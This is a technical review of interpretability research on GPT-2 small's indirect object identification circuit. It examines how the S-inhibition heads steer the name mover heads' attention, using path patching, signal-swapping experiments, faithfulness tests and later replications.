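# Re-examinations of the S-inhibition to name mover pathway in GPT-2 small

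## The task, the attention heads and the claim under test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights and the numbers that pass between its parts to find which parts produce a given behaviour and by what steps. They call such a set of parts a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. This circuit has become a standard test case, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders call it the most studied circuit in any language model in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024).

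The link in the middle of this circuit runs from four attention heads, which Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads, to three later ones, the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues claimed that the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, and that this is why the model produces the right name. Researchers have since tested the link with half a dozen kinds of experiment, which do not all measure the same thing. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the task and of the arithmetic inside an attention head.

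### The task

GPT-2 small processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, a score for how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Each of the model's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, and head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

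The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt, with the four positions that matter marked, is:

> When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S) and appears twice, at S1 and S2. The model makes its prediction at END, the last token, which here is "to". One simple rule that solves every such prompt is to list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

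Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with 100 English first names and with common places and objects, each a single token long. The IO name comes first in the opening clause of ABB prompts, like the one above, and second in BAB prompts. (Some papers write ABBA and BABA, counting the answer as a fourth name.) Both orders matter because a model that always picked the first name would get every ABB prompt right.

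Most experiments on the circuit measure the logit difference, which is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. A positive value means that the model gives the correct name the higher probability. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, with IO ahead of S 99.3% of the time. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so on a prompt where it is exactly 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". It shows partial damage that a count of correct answers would miss, because an intervention can halve the logit difference and still leave nearly every answer correct. However, it doesn't change when an intervention raises or lowers both logits equally. It also leaves out the probability given to other words, which is substantial, since the mean probability of IO was only 49%.

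### Queries, keys and values

The components of a transformer communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Every attention head and MLP then computes an output from the current vectors and adds it back in. Researchers call these two operations "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. Because the outputs are added, the vector at END just before layer 9 is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of 108 heads and 9 MLPs, and researchers can study how each term affects later computation.

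An attention head does two separable jobs. It settles how much to take from each earlier position, and it determines what to take from there. For the first job the head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector $x_j$ at every position up to and including the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Queries and keys in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions. The attention score of position $i$ on position $j$ is their dot product, scaled by the square root of 64:

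$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{8} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{8}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

A softmax over $j$ converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. For the second job the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

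These formulas omit two details of the real model. First, the model adds constant bias terms to queries and keys. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) absorbs these terms into the same product by appending a 1 to each residual vector. Second, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales every residual vector before a head uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this operation into the weights, but not the scaling factor, because it depends on the vector.

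### How one head redirects another

An attention head reads the residual stream three times, to compute its queries, keys and values, so a head in an earlier layer can influence it in three ways. The earlier head's output can change what information the later head moves by entering its values, or where that information comes from by entering its keys or queries. Elhage and colleagues call these value, key and query composition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, use the S-inhibition to name mover link as their example of query composition.

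The algebra is short. Let $o$ be the vector that an S-inhibition head adds at END, and let $r$ be everything else in the stream there, so that $x_{\text{END}} = r + o$. A name mover's score on position $j$ then splits into two terms:

$$s_j = \frac{r^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{8} + \frac{o^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{8}$$

What decides between the two names is the gap between the score on IO and the score on S1. The S-inhibition head's share of that gap is

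$$\delta = \frac{o^\top W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{IO}} - x_{\text{S1}})}{8}$$

Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the ratio of the name mover's attention on "Mary" to its attention on the first "John" grows by a factor of $e^{\delta}$. If $\delta$ were 2, the ratio would be about 7.4 times what it would be without the S-inhibition head. The S-inhibition head wrote only at END, so the vectors at the name positions, $x_{\text{IO}}$ and $x_{\text{S1}}$, are unchanged.

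Later papers return repeatedly to two features of this formula. First, $\delta$ is only a difference, so a head can make it positive by lowering the score on S1 or by raising the score on IO. Wang and colleagues' term "inhibition" implies that the score on S1 is lowered. Second, $x_{\text{S1}}$ contains information about both the name at S1 and its position in the sentence, and the vector $o$ can single out S1 by either property or by both.

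The split is exact only if the scaling factor of the layer normalisation stays fixed, but adding $o$ to the stream changes that factor. The S-inhibition heads also affect the query through the MLPs in layers 7 and 8, which receive the heads' output before the first name mover does. Wang and colleagues treat such routes through MLPs as part of the direct connection between two heads, and exclude only routes through other attention heads.

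Merullo and colleagues measure the effect on the name mover's attention rather than on the logits. Their inhibition score is the head's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. The score is 1 when the head attends only to IO, −1 when it attends only to S1, and 0 when it attends to both equally.

### The circuit from the repeated name to the output

The full circuit has 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes.

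| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head |

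The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and, according to Wang and colleagues, record its position. A second route reaches the same result in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "went", and induction heads at S2 then attend to "went" by matching on that information. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of B after "A B … A". In this circuit, their output seems to act as a pointer to S1 and as a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that happens.

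At this stage, all the model's information about the repetition is at S2, but the model makes its prediction at END. S-inhibition heads move the information from S2 to END. On average, they give 0.51 of their attention at END to S2, and the information they copy includes the output of the duplicate token and induction heads. This is value composition, and it explains how a head can write information about the position of S1 without attending to S1. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand why these heads attend to S2.

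The name movers come next. They give IO an average attention of 0.59 and copy whatever name they attend to. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual vector of a name after the first MLP and passed it through a name mover's value and output matrices and on to the logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights alone, also puts all three under name copying. A name mover that attended to "John" would therefore raise the logit of "John" just as readily, so the right answer depends on which name the heads attend to.

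The name movers' attention could in principle fall on the correct name because of the keys at the two names as well as the query at END. Wang and colleagues set the keys aside with a brief argument. The IO name comes early in the sentence, before anything shows which name will be the subject of the second clause, so its key is unlikely to hold much task-specific information. They then searched for the sources of the query and found the S-inhibition heads.

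The last two classes complicate experiments more than the explanation of the circuit. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 does much the same in ordinary text, where it suppresses words that have appeared before and that earlier components already predict. Backup name movers normally contribute little, but they take over much of the copying when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

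All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, embeddings or layer normalisation in the experiments that define the circuit, so the circuit describes how information moves between positions but not what happens to it at each position.

### Ablation, nodes and edges

Researchers test whether a component matters by removing the information it carries and measuring how the logit difference changes. This is called ablation, and its three common forms differ in what replaces the component's output.

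Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average as a kind of constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. Resample ablation, which many papers call activation patching, replaces the output with the same component's output on one other prompt, so the replacement is a value the model actually produces.

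In mean and resample ablation, the choice of the other prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause of the worked sentence keeps John as the subject but puts the repeated name first. Replacing both occurrences of "John" with "Paul" changes the name and leaves its position the same. For wholesale removal, Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts, which fill the same templates with three unrelated names, as in Miller and colleagues' example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts contain no repeated name for the circuit to detect. Averaging over IOI prompts would not have worked, since every one of them contains a repeated name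 and the average would preserve that fact. Wang and colleagues also averaged separately for each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

Experimenters must also choose how much of a component's influence to cut. In the usual picture of the model as a graph, a node is a component such as a head, and an edge is the direct connection from one component's output to another's input. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states that patching a node is the same as patching all the edges that leave it. Miller and colleagues count a head's query, key and value inputs as separate receivers.

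The hypothesis concerns twelve edges, from each of the four S-inhibition heads to the query input of each of the three name movers. Ablating head 8.10 as a node does not isolate its edges to the name movers, because the change also reaches the negative name movers, the backup name movers, several MLPs and the final logits. A drop in the logit difference therefore shows that 8.10 matters, but not how.

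Redundancy can make the results of both kinds of ablation misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate, where either of two components is enough. Removing one therefore has little effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it was doing nothing.

### Four claims in one

People who call the S-inhibition account of GPT-2 small right or refuted may be referring to any of four statements.

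1. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 act on the queries of the name movers, and thereby shift their attention from S1 to IO.
2. The signal that these heads write is mainly about position (where the repeated name first stood), with a smaller part about the token (which name it is).
3. The surrounding circuit of 26 heads accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task.
4. The same mechanism operates beyond the 15 templates, in other kinds of sentence and in other models.

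The first statement is about wiring. The most direct way to test it is to intervene on the twelve edges, and Wang and colleagues based it on one such intervention, path patching. The second statement is about content, so testing it requires experiments that change the position while holding the name fixed, or the reverse. It could be wrong even if the first is right, because the four heads might redirect the name movers using some other information. Wang and colleagues supported it by swapping the two signals separately, but acknowledged that they could not say precisely what either signal consists of.

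Evidence on the third statement comes from ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring faithfulness, or how closely what remains matches the full model. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A faithfulness score alone can neither confirm the pathway nor rule it out, because a low score may reflect a gap elsewhere in the circuit, and a set of heads can reproduce an output without communicating in the way its discoverers describe. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) shows how one of the first and third statements can hold without the other. It takes the S-inhibition and name mover heads as given and traces inputs that the circuit leaves out. Some of these change the queries that the name movers use to select a name, and others change the keys at the IO position, the input that Wang and colleagues had set aside.

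Wang and colleagues were most tentative about the fourth statement. They hoped that a detailed account of one narrow task would reveal phenomena that occur more widely, and they took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. A small number of heads acted directly on the logits there too, but not all of them attended to IO and S.

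## The original interventions on the S-inhibition to name mover path

Wang and colleagues supported the statements about wiring and content with two separate experiments. To test the wiring, they changed only what the S-inhibition heads contribute to the name movers' queries. To test the content, they replaced the heads' entire output with their output on sentences in which the repeated name, its position or both were different. Only the second experiment separated the name and position signals, and it changed them along every route out of the heads, so neither experiment measured each signal's effect through the name movers' queries alone.

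### Path patching step by step

Path patching requires two prompts, a sender, and one or more receivers. Wang and colleagues always used an IOI prompt as the original and an ABC prompt from the same template as the replacement. Suppose the sender is S-inhibition head 8.10 and the receiver is the query of name mover 9.9. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
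2. Run it on the ABC prompt and store those activations too.
3. Start a third run on the original prompt. Freeze the output of every attention head at its value from step 1, except for 8.10, which receives its value from step 2.
4. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute during this run, and record the query that 9.9 computes from the altered residual stream.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, insert the recorded query into 9.9, and compute everything else as usual. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

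In the last run, head 8.10 has its normal output again, and the MLPs, the negative name movers and the final logits all receive it. Only the query of 9.9 reflects the ABC prompt. Head 9.9 may then attend to a different name and copy it, and later layers respond to that change. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads isolates the direct path. Head 7.9, for example, could affect 9.9 by changing the output of 8.6, which changes 9.9's query. Freezing 8.6 blocks that route. With all the other heads frozen, 7.9 can affect 9.9 only directly through the residual stream or through MLPs.

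Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths, and their small example shows how a path differs from a node. Let $f_0$ stand for an S-inhibition head and $f_1$ for a name mover in a network with two layers and a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Let $x'$ be the ABC prompt. Patching $f_0$ as a node changes both of its appearances, whereas patching its path through $f_1$ changes only the first:

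$$\text{node: } f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x') + x \qquad\quad \text{path: } f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The two results differ by the direct contribution of $f_0$ to the output. The difference is much larger in GPT-2 small because an S-inhibition head's output reaches dozens of later components.

Wang and colleagues altered the path they were interested in. A large drop in that test shows that the model uses the path, but not that the path is sufficient on its own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also run the opposite test, in which they feed the replacement prompt to every path that is unimportant under a hypothesis and check that the output hardly changes. They add that this kind of localisation identifies which parts matter, but not what they compute.

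### The four heads and the name movers' attention

Wang and colleagues patched the paths from other heads to the name movers' queries. Doing this for each of four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, significantly reduced the logit difference. When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO, which is why Wang and colleagues called the four S-inhibition heads.

This is strong evidence for the first statement. A changed query can affect a head only by changing its attention pattern, and the measured attention moved towards the wrong name, not just to some other word. The S-inhibition heads also attend to S2, where the information about the repetition is, which fits the account.

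The word "inhibition" has less support, because the same shift would occur if the heads normally raised the score on IO instead of lowering the score on S1. The experiment also doesn't show whether the heads use the position signal, the token signal or both, because an ABC prompt has no repeated name and the replacement therefore removes both signals.

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment in *MURANO*, a paper on software for interpretability experiments, and conclude that the original result holds for two of the three name movers. They patched the S-inhibition heads' contribution to each name mover's query and measured the change in logit difference as a share of the gap between normal and corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by 28.9% of the gap through 9.9 and by 22.8% through 10.0, but rose by 4.9% through 9.6.

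The exception may have arisen because head 9.6 did not respond to the change, or because later components offset its response. Bayat Makou and colleagues report the effect on the logit difference but not on the attention of 9.6, so their results don't distinguish these explanations. They also used one fixed set of prompts and one way of corrupting them, and did not test how sensitive the results are to either choice. Until someone measures the attention of 9.6 under the same patch, the evidence for the four edges into that head is weaker than the evidence for the eight into 9.9 and 10.0.

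In the same replication, mean ablation of all three name movers left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.48 before, 3.52 after), which seems to contradict their importance. Backup heads probably account for much of this, since they can take over when the ablated name movers no longer favour either name. Patching a name mover's query can do damage that ablation does not, because the head still copies a name and may copy the wrong one.

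*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tests the path in the other direction, on prompts where GPT-2 small wrongly prefers S. The 26-head circuit gets many of these prompts right, so it fails to reproduce those mistakes. The researchers restored more heads at selected positions until the circuit reproduced 137 more of the errors. They then isolated the resulting change in the part of the S-inhibition heads' output that comes from attending to S2. When they patched only that change into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, with keys and values fixed, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

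*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* shows that changing the S-inhibition signal to these queries can reverse an answer. The intervention did not isolate the twelve edges, because the receivers also included the negative and backup name movers. The 137 prompts were also selected from the less than 1% of prompts on which the model fails, and most of the other heads were ablated during the intervention.

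### The untested keys and values

Wang and colleagues did not apply path patching to the name movers' keys and values. They left out the keys because the IO name comes early in the sentence, and the values because the heads appeared simply to copy the names they attend to. For the S-inhibition heads, one step earlier in the circuit, they traced influences through queries, keys and values.

The omission matters little for the S-inhibition heads. These heads write only at END, so they can redirect the name movers' attention between "Mary" and the first "John" only through the query. Consistent with this, Bayat Makou and colleagues found no measurable change when they patched the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' values.

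The omission matters more for the claim that the S-inhibition signal explains the choice of name. A key can make one name attract more attention than another even if it carries no information about the repetition. In the error study, replacing only the name movers' keys at IO with those from the extended circuit reproduced the wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the keys at either occurrence of S, or at all remaining positions, did not reproduce it on any prompt.

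The changed keys at IO depend on five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10), whose outputs later MLPs transform. Franco and Crovella reached a compatible conclusion by a different method, tracing the parts of a head's input that contribute most to its attention scores. They note that earlier work had not identified which heads supply the features the name movers use at the IO position, and they found that the model adds important ones very early. The queries have the larger role in these results, but the keys that Wang and colleagues set aside also affect which name the model predicts.

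### Swapping the position and token signals

To separate the position signal from the token signal, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs, and inserted them into runs on the original sentences.

They altered the sentences in three ways. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping IO and S1 in the first clause inverts the position signal but keeps the token signal. Making IO the subject of the second clause inverts both signals. Combining these changes gives six sets of prompts, including the original. The table shows them for the sentence about Mary and John, with "Anna" and "Paul" as the random names. The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" in the original sentence.

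| Position signal | Token signal | Names in the source sentence | Logit difference | Fitted value | Observed minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Mary and John … John | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| Original | Random | Anna and Paul … Paul | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| Original | Inverted | John and Mary … Mary | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| Inverted | Original | John and Mary … John | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
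| Inverted | Random | Paul and Anna … Paul | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Inverted | Inverted | Mary and John … Mary | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

The position signal clearly matters more than the token signal. Inverting it alone makes the model prefer "John" on average, whereas inverting the token signal alone only weakens the preference for "Mary". Inverting both produces −3.16, so changing the output of four of the model's 144 heads is enough to reverse its normal preference almost completely.

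The fitted values come from Wang and colleagues' approximation

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ takes the same two values, and 0 for a random name. By this measure, the position signal has about 2.3 times the effect of the token signal.

The formula adds the effects of the position and token signals, which is a reasonable approximation. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is original, by 4.41 when it is random and by 4.93 when it is inverted. These three reductions are close to each other, and they would be equal if the signals did not interact.

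However, all six observed values lie above the fitted ones, by 0.28 on average. Wang and colleagues give the mean error as 7% of the normal logit difference, which is small, but errors that all have the same sign suggest that the formula lacks a constant. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average size of the error to about 0.10 and, because the six cases are balanced, leave the other two coefficients unchanged.

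Taken literally, such a constant would be a preference for the IO name that does not depend on either signal. With both signals at zero, "Mary" would still be about 1.3 times as probable as "John". Some information about the right answer would then reach the output without passing through the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues' two-signal formula does not allow for that.

The six cases cannot confirm this reading, because none of them has a neutral position signal. The average logit difference is 2.59 with the original position signal and −2.04 with the inverted one. Either a constant preference for IO or an inverted signal somewhat weaker than the original would produce this asymmetry. Inserting S-inhibition outputs from ABC prompts, where no name repeats, would help distinguish the two explanations.

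### What the swap leaves open about the route

In this experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs and let every later component respond. They did not use path patching because the backup and negative name movers depend on earlier heads of the same kinds, and freezing heads would have hidden those interactions. The six logit differences therefore measure the total effect of the four heads, and the coefficients 2.31 and 0.99 do not describe the name movers' queries alone. The total includes whatever the four heads contribute through the negative name movers, the backup name movers, the MLPs and the final logits.

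For a given connection between two heads, Franco and Crovella edited a small part of the sending head's output in two ways. A global edit changed the input to all later components, while a local edit changed the input to only one receiving head. Sometimes the global edit had the greater effect, perhaps because several paths share the signal. In other cases the local edit did, perhaps because other components partly compensated for the global one. A total effect is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the effect of one path.

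Wang and colleagues measured the three name movers' attention after two of the replacements. With random names, their attention shifted only partly away from IO. With both signals inverted, they attended to S1 and copied it. According to the paper, the two signals account for the full average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1. So the signals affect the name movers, but the swap doesn't show how much of the change in the logits passes through these heads or whether their queries receive the signals directly.

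### Where the signals come from and what position means

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of swap to find the source of the position signal. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, which act at S2, with those from sentences with an altered position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The position signal therefore comes mostly from these earlier heads, while the token signal must reach the S-inhibition heads in some other way, presumably from the name at S2 itself.

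That result applies to the earlier heads as a group and doesn't establish what each one copies. *InversionView* (2024), which introduces a method for reading information from activations, points out that Wang and colleagues showed where duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend but only hypothesised that these heads pass on a position.

"Position" could mean at least three things: the absolute place of S1 in the text, its distance from S2, or whether the repeated name came first or second. In the worked sentence, S1 is six tokens before S2. Exchanging the two names moves S1 to eight tokens before S2 and changes both its absolute place and its order relative to the other name. The signal-swapping experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the three.

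One control rules out the first possibility. Wang and colleagues took S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer prefix, which shifts all the names later but keeps the distance between S1 and S2 the same. Inserting these outputs barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57. If the heads had written an absolute position, the name movers' attention would have been steered away from the wrong position, and the logit difference should have dropped.

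The longer prefix also leaves the order of the names unchanged, so it cannot distinguish distance from order. Lengthening the text between S1 and S2 while keeping the same name first could do so. Wang and colleagues expected most of the signal to concern relative position, but wrote that "we do not have a complete answer" about its exact content.

Later papers mostly describe the signal in terms of the order of the names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises it as an instruction not to attend to the first or second name, and Merullo and colleagues could switch head 9.9's attention between the two names by scaling a single direction in the output of head 8.10. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder features also suggest a match between position information in the name movers' queries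 and in their keys.

The two-signal description would be incomplete even with a precise definition of position, because the signal also varies with words other than the names. In the study of model errors, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with the information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences the choice of name partly through the S-inhibition heads, although it is unclear from this experiment which property of the object is responsible.

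## Ablating everything outside the circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated all attention heads except the circuit's 26. The resulting faithfulness score of 87% depends heavily on details of the ablation. A few experiments in this line of work are also relevant to the S-inhibition heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the mean logit difference of the full model over IOI prompts, and $F(C)$ that of the circuit. To compute $F(C)$, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean on ABC prompts from the same template. They did the same to the circuit's heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them, which left 1.1% of head-position pairs intact.

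Their criterion of faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

The gap between 3.10 and 3.56 is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit's score is 87%. An appendix to the paper lists 2.62 instead of 3.10 for what appears to be the same circuit, which would make the score 74%. The paper does not explain the difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion of completeness. They remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

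$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example, let $K$ be the one circuit the researcher found. Removing $K$ from $C$ leaves nothing, but removing it from the model leaves the other copy, so the mismatch is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small mismatches. But when they built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, the mismatch reached 3.09. That is nearly the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is clearly incomplete by this test.

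The greedy sets mix heads from several classes, so it is hard to say what is missing. Each of the four sets that Wang and colleagues print contains at least one previous token head and one induction head, but only one set contains an S-inhibition head (8.6). This may mean that the model has other ways to detect the repeated name, which would not affect the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, but four sets are too few to be confident.

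Minimality is the requirement that every head $v$ in the circuit should matter. For each one there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ still makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be large for some } K$$

Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the normal logit difference. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a head also passes if removing it improves the circuit, as happened with name mover 9.6. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found an effect in the same unexpected direction when they patched the path through this head.

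The data behind the minimality test also show how much the circuit depends on each class.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Both negative name movers | 4.07 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |
| Both previous token heads | 1.31 |
| All four induction heads | 0.97 |
| All three duplicate token heads | 0.60 |
| All four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

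Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference the most. With all four removed, restoring only 8.10 raises it to 1.01, only 7.9 to 0.92, only 8.6 to 0.86 and only 7.3 to 0.43. These separate gains add up to 2.26, close to the 2.38 that all four heads restore together. If the heads were redundant, each would restore most of the loss alone, and the separate gains would add up to far more than 2.38. Each head therefore seems to contribute separately, with 7.3 contributing the least.

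Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The naive circuit omits both the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, and other heads that raise it, so the effects of these omissions can cancel out. Completeness tests revealed the omissions even when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, because the model still performed well after removals that severely reduced the naive circuit's performance. When the sets were chosen greedily, the naive and full circuits did about equally badly.

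### Backup heads and self-repair

The circuit has 26 heads rather than 18 because it includes eight backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%. They repeated their search for heads that act directly on the logits and found that others had taken over. They labeled eight of these backup name movers, using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff.

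Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four already acted much like name movers, two attended equally to IO and S1 and copied both, one favoured S1, and one attended to S2. After the ablation, the negative name movers also lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 raised it. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness, but they did not test this. McDougall and colleagues' account of head 10.7 suggests a more specific mechanism, in which that head has less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

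Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component does. Suppose the name movers normally contribute $D$ to the logit difference, and the other heads contribute an extra $R$ once the name movers are gone. The experimenter measures only $D - R$. Here that was 5% of 3.56, or about 0.18. The result would be the same if $D$ were 2 and $R$ were 1.82, or if the name movers had barely mattered in the first place.

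The same thing can happen on the path from the S-inhibition heads. If patching a name mover's query makes it write less of "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, and the final logit of "Mary" falls by less than the name mover's own output does. The drops that path patching measures are therefore probably too small. Attention is a safer measurement, because a later layer cannot change where an earlier head attends. This problem therefore doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' finding that the name movers shift their attention towards S1, at least for the two name movers in layer 9.

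The model seems much less able to make up for the loss of the S-inhibition heads than for the loss of the name movers. Within the circuit, which includes the backup name movers, removing the three name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.11, while removing the four S-inhibition heads leaves 0.24. A natural explanation is that the backup name movers also need the signal from the S-inhibition heads to pick the right name.

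Ablating main and backup components together is one way around self-repair. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which compares IOI circuits in a normally trained and an adversarially trained model, uses a version of this method to recover backup components. The resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 nodes and were far from fully faithful.

### How the score changes with the ablation

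Miller and colleagues varied the test that produced the 87% figure for the IOI circuit, along with the prompts and the averaging method. They list six choices that ablating a circuit requires, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges and what to replace them with. No two of the seven published studies they examined made all six choices the same way.

| Setting in the original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
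|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes | Ablate edges | Substantially higher |
| Mean over ABC prompts | Value from one ABC prompt | Lower |
| Separate token positions | No distinction between positions | Lower |
| About seven ABC prompts per template | More ABC prompts | Higher |
| ABB and BAB prompts together | Each order separately | Higher for BAB than for ABB |
| Percentage of the averages | Average of the percentages | Substantially higher |

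The difference between mean and resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. This difference probably has the same cause as the effect of the number of ABC prompts. A value from a single ABC prompt carries that prompt's names into the model. A mean over seven prompts still carries traces of names, and a mean over a hundred carries fewer. Later heads may react to this information about names. If so, the score would rise steadily as averaging removes it, and Miller and colleagues observed such a rise.

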